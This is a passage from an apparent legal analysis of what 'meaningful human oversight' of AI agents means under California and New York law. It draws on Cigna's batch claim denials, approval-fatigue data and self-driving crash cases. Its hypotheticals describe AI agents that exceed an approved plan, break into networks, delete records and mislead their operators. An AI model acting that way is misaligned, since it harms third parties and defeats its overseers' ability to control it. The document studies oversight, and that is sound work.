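That reasoning may still help a judge decide whether an approval click can be "meaningful", since European regulators, a Dutch appeal court and the British Parliament have all rejected purely nominal involvement. She would probably look first for a definition in her own state's law, and treat agreement abroad as support for a reading she had already found in the text.

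Foreign guidance could matter more in a dispute about good faith. Several companies covered by the state laws also operate in Britain, where the ICO has been supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suppose an employee at one of these companies approves its agents' work without reading it. The company treats those approvals as "no meaningful human involvement" when it complies with British law, but publicly assures Californians that they are meaningful oversight. It could point out that the two laws differ, but it would still have to explain why it was reasonable to use "meaningful" in two senses for the same approvals.

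## Definitions of human review already in California and New York law

A judge looking for a definition in state law will find more help in California than in New York. A California regulation now in force sets conditions for "human involvement" in automated decisions. New York's legislature has twice enacted a definition of "meaningful human review" but repealed it both times before it applied to anyone. A New York judge could therefore use that definition only as evidence of how lawmakers understand the words.

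### California's conditions for human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) makes rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. Some of these rules cover businesses that use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, a home or a job. The business must tell the person about the technology, explain its use on request and often let them opt out. These duties don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision.

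The rules apply to technology that replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". As Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the text, human involvement requires a reviewer to:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision";
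- "review and analyze the output", along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- "have the authority to make or change the decision" on the basis of that analysis.

The knowledge condition is fairly modest. A loan officer must know what a credit score of 640 predicts and how often such predictions fail, but not how the software calculated the score. The authority condition excludes a junior clerk who is only allowed to pass the result on. According to a guide in National Law Review, the work is likely to fall to relatively "high-up" staff for this reason.

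The analysis condition is the hardest to meet. The reviewer must examine the output, so an expert with full authority who approves it unread does not count as involved. The reviewer must also consider other relevant information, such as the applicant's payslips. For an AI agent, reading the agent's own account of its plan would not be enough if other evidence were available to check it against.

The agency reached this test by narrowing a broader one. Its formal proposal of 22 November 2024 also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision because its output is a key factor in that decision (CPPA, 2025). Under that draft, a loan officer who studied a score carefully and then relied mainly on it would still have made an automated decision, much as under the European court's reasoning in SCHUFA. In February 2025 CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, asked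 the agency to limit opt-outs to significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency published a narrower text on 9 May. Freshfields explains that under the final version, technology must substantially replace human decisionmaking, not just facilitate it.

The agency thus changed its test from how much the output influenced the result to what the reviewer did. A developer could cite that change on behalf of an operator who studies an agent's plan and agrees with all of it. But the agency had a practical motive. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, it said the narrowing would simplify the rules and reduce costs for business.

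The agency's board unanimously approved the rules on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules, so there is no body of enforcement decisions yet on what counts as human involvement.

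The rules treat review after a decision differently. According to the Mondaq version of the Lowenstein article, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if the person can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. As in British law, the original decision still counts as automated, so a developer cannot rely on this rule to call a later review of an agent's logs "oversight".

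### New York's definition, enacted and repealed twice

The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, barred state agencies from using automated systems without "continued and operational meaningful human review" when the systems were used to deliver public benefits or would materially affect someone's rights, safety or welfare.

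The act defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by one or more people. Those people had to "understand the risks, limitations, and functionality" of the system and be trained to use it. They also needed "authority to intervene or alter the decision under review", including the power to approve, deny or modify whatever the system recommended or decided.

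Each element excludes a different kind of nominal reviewer. An official who reads monthly reports on a benefits program but cannot pause it has oversight without control. A caseworker does not understand the program's limitations if they don't know that it tends to flag relatives as fraudsters when they share an address. A supervisor who may only approve decisions has no authority to alter them. The words "continued and operational", which appeared in the duty but not in the definition, would have prevented an agency from relying on a single sign-off given when it bought the software.

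An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Assembly also called for trained reviewers who understood the system's risks and shortcomings, but it required only "review or oversight" and gave reviewers authority only to alter the decision. The drafters later changed "or" to "and", required control as well, and gave reviewers the power to intervene. They apparently thought a person could oversee a system without reviewing it meaningfully.

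Governor Hochul signed the act on 21 December 2024, and its human-review duty was due to start a year later. She signed an amendment removing that duty on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The amending bill, S. 822 in the New York State Senate (2025), also deleted the act's definition of human review and left agencies mainly with duties to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

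In June 2025, the month they first passed the RAISE Act, lawmakers also passed S. 7599-C (New York State Senate, 2025), which restored the definition almost word for word and extended it to local government. The bill did not clearly restore the duty, because it mentioned human review only in its rules on impact assessments. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50, the same day as the first RAISE Act. Less than three weeks later, its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced S. 8831 (New York State Senate, 2026) to repeal the whole article that contained the definition. Hochul signed the repeal in February 2026.

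Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical account of the act's job protections, points out that neither set of human-review rules ever bound an agency. It also reports that the sponsor's memorandum for the 2025 amendment described some provisions as unnecessarily burdensome, and that the 2026 memorandum referred to a negotiated change. Neither explanation implies that lawmakers thought they had defined meaningful review wrongly. They no longer needed to define the term once they had dropped the rules that used it.

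### The two tests and a security scan

| | California regulation | New York's repealed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Term defined | "human involvement" | "meaningful human review" |
| What the person examines | the output and other relevant information | the decision-making process |
| Knowledge | how to interpret and use the output | risks, limitations and functionality, with training |
| Power | to make or change the decision | to intervene or alter the decision |
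| Timing | before the decision | throughout the system's use, under the accompanying duty |
| Effect of passing | the decision is outside the rules | the agency could use the system |

Neither test was written for AI agents, but both can be tried on a hypothetical case. An engineer at a shipping company asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's network. The agent proposes a one-page plan to scan 2,000 servers overnight for known flaws and report what it finds. She reads and approves the plan, then goes home. By morning the agent has issued 6,000 commands that she has not seen.

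Under California's test, she was probably involved in the decision to run the scan. She understands scanning, could have refused, and read what she approved. The case for her involvement is stronger if she also compared the plan with the company's list of servers, because the regulation requires a reviewer to consider relevant information beyond the output. She reviewed none of the individual commands, but most of them only carry out the plan and are not new decisions.

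That reasoning fails if the agent departs from the plan. During the night it might find an open connection to a customer's network, enter it and delete the customer's records. She would have made no decision about that, and there would be no human involvement under California's test, however carefully she had read the plan.

New York's definition, read with the accompanying duty, is harder for the engineer to meet than California's, even if the agent keeps to the plan, because nobody oversaw or controlled the process after she reviewed the proposal and left. She could have met New York's test without reading 6,000 commands if she had followed a running log, been trained in how agents exceed their instructions, and been able to halt the scan. If she had approved the plan without reading it, she would fail both states' tests, whatever her expertise and authority.

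An authorized scan that stays within bounds is not a cyberattack, so the oversight clause matters only if the agent breaks into the customer's network and the damage is catastrophic. A court that looked at the break-in separately would conclude under either definition that nobody was meaningfully overseeing it. A court that treated the whole night as one course of conduct might count her approval of the plan as meaningful oversight, and the developer would find some support in California's test. The definitions help a court judge what a person did, but they don't settle how much of the agent's activity her approval covers.

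### Whether a court should borrow them

Courts in both states read laws on the same subject together, a practice lawyers call *in pari materia*. The New York Court of Appeals did so in *Plato's Cave v. State Liquor Authority* (1986), but recognized an exception where the legislature clearly intended otherwise. In *Walker v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court said laws are related if they concern the same people or things, or have the same purpose.

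Supporters of borrowing these definitions would first argue that all three rules reward showing that a person took part. Doing so lets a lender avoid the privacy rules and a developer avoid the oversight clause, and it would have let a New York agency use its software. In each case, a sign-off given without thought would defeat the rule. California's regulation is an especially close match because, like the clause, it applies only when human involvement is missing.

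The timing also supports the argument. The CPPA's board voted about seven weeks before California's legislature passed SB 53, and Hochul signed New York's restored definition and the first RAISE Act on the same day. According to the argument, it would be odd for a state's officials to require knowledge, examination and authority from the person who reviews a loan, but accept approval without examination from the person in charge of an agent that can shut down hospitals.

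But the laws have different purposes, and that can stop a court from applying a provision of one law to another. In *Walker*, a mother whose daughter had died after treatment by prayer argued that an exemption for such treatment in a child-support law also protected her from a manslaughter charge. The court disagreed because the child-support law was meant to secure support for children, while the manslaughter law was meant to protect them from grave harm. A developer could similarly argue that privacy rules protect an individual from an unfair decision, while SB 53 is meant to inform the state of disasters. New York's definition also expressly applied only "for the purpose of this article".

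The legislatures' silence is another objection. The California Supreme Court said in *Pasadena Police Officers Association v. City of Pasadena* (1990) that when a legislature uses a term in one place and leaves it out in another, courts should not read it into the place where it was left out. In *Pajak v. Pajak* (1982), New York's Court of Appeals refused to add a mental illness defense to a divorce law that did not mention one, and treated the omission as deliberate.

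This objection is weak in California. The definition of human involvement came from an agency, and the state office that reviews regulations approved it only after lawmakers had passed SB 53, so this is not a case of lawmakers using a definition in one statute and omitting it from another.

The argument from omission is stronger in New York. When lawmakers introduced the RAISE amendment on 6 January 2026, an enacted New York law already defined meaningful human review. Two days later they had a bill before them to repeal that definition, and by the end of March they had enacted both bills without defining the oversight clause. They most likely wanted to match California, whose wording the governor had proposed from the start. If so, the omission is weaker evidence that they rejected the definition. The case for using the definition is also weaker, because the clause's wording came from another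 state's statute.

New York's definition also differs in structure, because it required review, oversight *and* control, so a reviewer who lacked any one of them did not qualify. The clause lists oversight, intervention *or* supervision, and on the better reading any one of these, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the clause. A court that imported the whole New York test would treat an attack as unsupervised even when a person watched it closely, if that person lacked training. The phrase "no meaningful" oversight is much too narrow to support that result.

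Courts and regulators would do better to borrow only parts of these definitions. Both require a person to examine something and to have the power to act on what she finds, which explains why an unread approval is not meaningful. There is less reason to borrow a formal training requirement, because a person can exercise real judgment without it. California's regulation deserves more weight than New York's definition because it is in force and makes the same kind of distinction as the clause.

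### By rule in New York, case by case in California

DIGIT, the New York office that implements the RAISE Act, could probably adopt a test of this kind under its power to make rules "as needed". A challenger would cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the Court of Appeals struck down indoor smoking rules that a state health council had written after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on any. The challenger could add that lawmakers had twice repealed a similar definition. DIGIT would have a good answer, because those repeals concerned what government agencies must do with their own software. Explaining an undefined phrase in a statute that DIGIT administers is also much closer to ordinary rulemaking than creating a smoking policy.

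However, DIGIT could not copy the LOADinG definition unchanged. A rule that required control in every case would cover attacks that a person had meaningfully overseen but not controlled, and an agency cannot extend a statute that way. DIGIT would also have to replace "decision" with a term that fits what an agent does, and say whether approval of a plan covers the commands that follow. New York normally requires at least 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule, so developers will almost certainly have to start complying on 1 January without a final rule.

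No California agency can define the phrase, and the CPPA's definition applies only to its own regulations. A court could still base questions for a witness on the conditions in that definition. The engineer would have to say what she understood about the plan, what she checked it against and whether she could have changed it. The judge could then decide whether her answers show meaningful oversight, without holding that the privacy rules apply.

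A California legislator could also ask the Attorney General for a formal opinion on the phrase. The state's Supreme Court said in *California Association of Psychology Providers v. Rank* (1990) that such opinions do not bind courts but deserve considerable weight. A developer would object that only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a judge might well discount an opinion that the Attorney General's office issued shortly before bringing a case.

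## Insurance denials, approval clicks and rubber-stamping

No court has ruled whether someone who approves an AI agent's actions without reading them is overseeing the agent. The closest American ruling is in a California lawsuit in which patients accuse the health insurer Cigna of having its doctors sign computer-selected denials in batches.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In many states, a health insurer may not refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. Cigna handles some cheap, routine tests and treatments through a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Its staff listed the procedures Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Software compares claims with the list, and Cigna pays those that match. Claims that don't match go to medical directors, the doctors who sign the denials.

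In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported with the Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took the figures from internal Cigna spreadsheets. At that average, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the same speed. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace of 50 denials in ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

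The figures are therefore plausible, but no court has tested them. Because the doctors signed in batches, the average doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a May 2025 court filing but didn't offer another number.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors never opened a patient's file. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials. He still defended the process because he thought it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

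One of those claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test. A Cigna medical director signed the denial. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor cited his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have been wrong, but did review the claim. If the first doctor signed without looking at anything about the patient, that doctor did not review the claim, whether or not the denial was correct.

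It is unclear how often PxDx denials were wrong. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that about 80 percent of a different group of its denials had been overturned. Those were denials of approval before treatment, under plans other than Cigna's commercial ones, so the figure is weak evidence about PxDx. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

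Patients sued Cigna in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023. In their amended complaint, they alleged that Cigna had wrongly withheld benefits. They also alleged that it had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, because plan documents said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Finally, they alleged that Cigna had broken California's Unfair Competition Law by violating a state statute that lets only a licensed physician, or another competent licensed professional, deny care as medically unnecessary.

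Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

Cigna argued that a medical director had made each decision because, even by the patients' account, doctors were using the system. Drozd rejected the idea that a plan requiring a medical director's decision lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He called Cigna's reading an abuse of discretion even under the standard most favorable to it. He also rejected the argument under the California statute, adding that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly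 cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm.

The patients lost on other points. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because none of them identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatment. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna filed sworn evidence that it had not used it on their claims, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. A fourth patient brought his state-law claim too late. The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, so the case continues without Kisting-Leung.

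In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it used the process to help pay for high-volume, low-cost care and to check whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna gives its fullest account in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where it says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. It argues that they could work quickly because the coverage policies already reflected the medical research. It also says that patients received letters giving the reasons for a denial, and that its doctors would reverse a denial on appeal if the patient showed that the care was necessary.

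This defence has some merit, because a doctor may not need the whole file to spot a claim's only defect if it is a diagnosis code that doesn't fit the policy. But 1.2 seconds is hardly enough time to read a procedure, a code and a policy, so the defence depends heavily on Cigna showing that the figure is wrong.

Cigna can also point out that people wrote the list, so the software only applies their rule, as in the ICO's payment-card example. A doctor who knows the list has some idea of what she is denying even if she does not read the claim. Even if this argument succeeds for Cigna, it would not help a developer whose agent had attacked a hospital much, because an AI agent chooses its own steps and a person who approves them unread may have no idea what she has allowed.

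By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the parties' proposed schedule, Cigna has until January to oppose that request.

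A California judge applying the oversight clause could cite Drozd's order but would not have to follow it, because it comes from a federal trial court and concerns other laws. The passage about pushing the button is also of limited use, because the plans and the health statute require a doctor to *make* the decision, whereas a person can supervise an agent that makes its own decisions. Although it is only one sentence about unproven allegations, the remark about 1.2 seconds is more relevant because it concerns oversight itself. Drozd doubted that such a brief look was oversight of any kind, and the clause requires meaningful oversight.

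California's legislature has since spelled out what a reviewing doctor must do. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not itself deny care as medically unnecessary. A qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. SB 53 has no such list, and a developer could argue that the legislature would have included one if it had wanted a particular kind of scrutiny. But SB 1120 covers thousands of similar decisions, and a comparable list would be hard to write for everything an AI agent might do.

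### The cat's paw

Employment law has a rule, known as "cat's paw," for approvals that rest on someone else's tainted recommendation. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling roasting chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws, and the monkey takes the chestnuts.

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to the firing of Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and Army reservist. Two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. The hospital's vice president of human resources, who did not share their hostility, read his personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that the warning was fabricated, but she never asked the supervisor who had issued it.

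The hospital argued that the supervisors' bias did not cause the dismissal because she had decided independently, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of such bias, intends the act to get the employee punished, and the act proximately causes the punishment. A later investigation does not automatically protect the employer, but it does if it leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased act. The biased report may remain a cause if the investigator relies on it without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it.

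The federal appeals court that covers New York extended this reasoning in *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016). A woman reported a colleague for sexual harassment, and he gave their employer doctored messages to discredit her. The employer refused to look at the messages on her phone and fired her. The court held that an employer can be liable when it negligently acts on a low-level employee's retaliatory lie.

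Both cases show that an approver can be honest and do some checking without making the decision entirely her own. That would help a state rebut a developer's claim that a person's approval made an agent's attack solely that person's act. The definition of catastrophic risk requires only that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm, and more than one cause can do that.

The rule is less helpful on whether oversight was meaningful. Suppose an agent tells an operator that 40 servers belong to a test network. She spends five minutes on its plan to erase them, asks two sensible questions and approves. The servers actually belong to a hospital. Under the reasoning in *Staub*, her approval would not break the causal link between the false report and the damage. But she did supervise the agent, and it misled her, as employees sometimes mislead good managers. If a court treated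 every such deception as a lack of meaningful oversight, the clause would cover attacks that happened under close human supervision.

*Staub* also depends on the motives of the person who made the recommendation, and an agent's mistake about who owns a server involves no obvious equivalent of a motive. A court could more safely borrow the Supreme Court's question about what the vice president's decision rested on apart from the supervisors' word. An operator who had compared the agent's list with the company's own inventory would have a good answer.

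### How people approve agents' actions

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The most detailed figures developers have published on how users respond concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that people stop paying close attention after many approvals, which is known as approval fatigue. It introduced a mode in which a second AI model screens the actions, but a model's approval is not human oversight.

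Users can also turn most prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving individual steps and started watching for problems.

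These figures measure real use, but only of one company's product, and people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up early. An approval rate also doesn't measure how many prompts people read. A 93 percent rate could come from a careful engineer whose agent mostly proposes sensible commands, or from someone who refuses only the prompts that look unfamiliar. Interruptions are more informative for the oversight clause, because a user who stops the agent when it goes wrong has intervened, even with every prompt switched off, while one who approves every prompt unread has not.

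Experiments on automation bias better show what people miss. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, most of them in health care, and found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent for moderately experienced ones and 46 percent for very experienced ones. These radiologists knew they were in a study and did not have to clear a batch of 50 insurance denials in ten seconds.

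Research on people who supervise AI agents is at an earlier stage. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on other people's research to argue that agents produce more material than their users can follow, and that long use weakens the skills they need to check that material. One study they cite found that experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan, which is when supervision matters most.

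Fatigue may also mean that asking for more approvals makes a system less safe. Turan (2026) explored this with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and used software to score their risk. The software sent actions above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer and let the rest through. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20 percent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach that floor after 65 reviews.

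| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if every action goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing every action was worse than reviewing about two-thirds or three-quarters of them. Turan makes clear that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and he knew of no study measuring how quickly people tire when checking agents' actions. A developer could cite the simulation as a reason to ask for fewer approvals, but it can't show a court how attentive any real reviewer was.

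### 2,000 prompts in a day

An engineer who had to answer 2,000 permission prompts in an eight-hour day would have 14.4 seconds for each, if she did nothing else. That is 12 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim, but less than the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each name on Lavender's list.

The average of 14.4 seconds available per prompt is weak evidence of how well the engineer supervises the agent. She might spend five seconds on each of 1,900 routine prompts, such as requests to read a file. That would take about two hours and 40 minutes and leave more than three minutes for each of the 100 risky ones. Or she might approve all 2,000 at one second each, finish in 33 minutes and spend the rest of the day on email. She would have the same average time available in both cases, but she would be supervising the agent only in the first.

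The number of prompts also depends on the product's design. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to approved files and network connections cut prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. A cut of that size would leave the engineer with 320 prompts and 90 seconds for each. She could give each decision more thought, and the limits would restrict what the agent could do between prompts.

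A court would therefore need to know what she saw. She has something to judge if the prompt displays the exact command, the machine it affects and the agent's reason, but not if it shows only "Continue?", however long she looks. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of anchoring, people's tendency to agree with a machine's answer when they see it before forming their own.

Her record of refusals would help too. Two thousand approvals with no refusals look suspicious, especially if some of the actions were plainly dangerous. But an engineer with a well-behaved agent may have little to refuse, and reasonable people disagree about which actions are safe. When Turan asked three AI personas to label his 125 actions, the cautious one labeled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Planting a few bad requests among the real ones and counting how many she stops would reveal more. Airports test baggage screeners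 this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

Reviewers must also be free in practice to reject a system's output. A second insurance case illustrates how an employer can remove that freedom without changing anyone's formal authority. In a Minnesota suit, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old patient, accuses UnitedHealth of relying on a program called nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for rehabilitation. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, internal documents set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the program's prediction, and those who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, employees could not depart from the program's prediction by more than that without risking discipline. An engineer whose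 manager penalizes her for slowing down an AI agent is in a similar position.

The power to stop the agent also matters, since an approval prompt is of little use if the agent can go ahead before she answers. But she could have that power without understanding enough to use it well. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) lists interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as three separate principles for managing agents. A court could likewise ask separately whether she could stop the agent and what she understood when she decided whether to stop it.

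Her expertise is relevant to that understanding. An engineer who knows the company's network can recognize a harmless command in two seconds, while a new employee might study it for a minute and learn nothing. The radiologists' results suggest that a court should not presume an expert noticed the problem, but her knowledge makes it more believable that she understood a command she approved quickly.

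### The token reviewer

Suppose a developer sells an agent that tests companies' defences by trying to break in, and requires each customer to appoint someone who must click to approve each intrusion. One customer appoints a temporary worker with no technical training, and he approves everything. If his clicks count as meaningful human oversight, the developer can leave unsupervised cyberattacks by this product out of its framework. It also need not report a materialized catastrophic risk if the agent breaks out of the test and does $2 billion of damage to hospitals while he clicks, because his approvals keep the incident outside the definition.

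The best argument for accepting approval clicks as meaningful oversight is that they are easy to verify. A developer can see whether a person approved an action, but usually not whether a customer's employee was paying attention. With a clear rule, the developer would also know in advance which incidents it had to report. Two other arguments are that the approver could have refused each time and that the change from "limited" to "no meaningful" involvement narrowed the clause.

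That argument would be strong if the clause said "no human approval", but counting every click as oversight gives the word "meaningful" no effect. If people approve all of an agent's proposals without reading them, the agent is in practice acting on its own, yet the company's records would show it as supervised. Uber required two signatures before it dismissed a driver, and the Amsterdam court avoided a similar result by not treating those signatures as sufficient proof of human involvement.

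Requiring real scrutiny creates a different problem, because developers cannot easily tell in advance what will count. The engineer with 2,000 prompts may read carefully in the morning and hardly at all by late afternoon, so the same employee's use of one product could move in and out of the definition in a single day. A developer with thousands of customers would have to guess how all their approvers behave. It could also be penalized for not reporting an incident if a court later decided that an approver had been less attentive than the developer believed.

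The two main duties reduce this uncertainty. A framework has to account for inattentive approval if it is foreseeable. For any widely used agent, it plainly is foreseeable, given what Anthropic has published about approval fatigue and the experimental evidence of automation bias.

After an incident, the question arises only if the harm was catastrophic. Such events should be very rare, so a company that reports every doubtful case will not report often. It may worry that a report will be used against it in a lawsuit, and reports exempt from public-records laws may still end up in court. But it is safer for the company to state the facts and explain why it believes the approver's work was meaningful than to stay silent.

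Developers can also make the question easier to answer by logging what each prompt displayed, how long it stayed on screen, what the approver opened and how often she refused. New York's DIGIT could specify which of these records it expects. The logs would help a company whose engineer examined the risky requests. They would also help the state meet its burden of proof, since a log of 2,000 approvals made one second apart, with no refusals, would be strong evidence that nobody was reading the prompts.

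## Drivers and safety operators who were not watching

Crash investigators often have better evidence of human attention than a log of approval clicks could provide. Cars with automated features record speed, steering and warnings, and some film the person at the wheel. In three American cases, a driver or test operator who was supposed to be monitoring such a car wasn't watching when it killed someone. The cases show how prosecutors, judges and a jury have treated people who failed to supervise an automated system, although none of the crashes could have been a catastrophic risk under the state laws because far too few people died.

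### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to monitor the road and the software and to take over in an emergency, and had trained her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had completed the same test route 73 times.

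The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 percent of her time looking down towards the bottom of the center console, where investigators concluded she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, so even in their version she was not watching the road.

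The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an imminent collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard at that point, partly to avoid false alarms, and relied on the operator instead. An alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, that system avoided hitting her in 17.

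The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" among the contributing factors. Uber had a camera facing each operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage before the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB's chairman called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organization that did not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

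Uber thus had two layers of human supervision on paper, an operator who watched the car and managers who watched the operator. Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. The county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Polk, 2019), and Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

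### People v. Riad

Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S in Gardena, California, on 29 December 2019 with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. A Tesla engineer later testified that there had been no braking, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

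Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appears to have been the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partially automated driving system. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but he pleaded no contest and received two years of probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*.

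The charges treated Riad as the driver, with a driver's full duties, even though software was steering. One victim's widow blamed both him and Tesla, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). Because Riad never went to trial, no court decided in his case how far Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective system for checking that drivers were paying attention, according to Fortune (2023).

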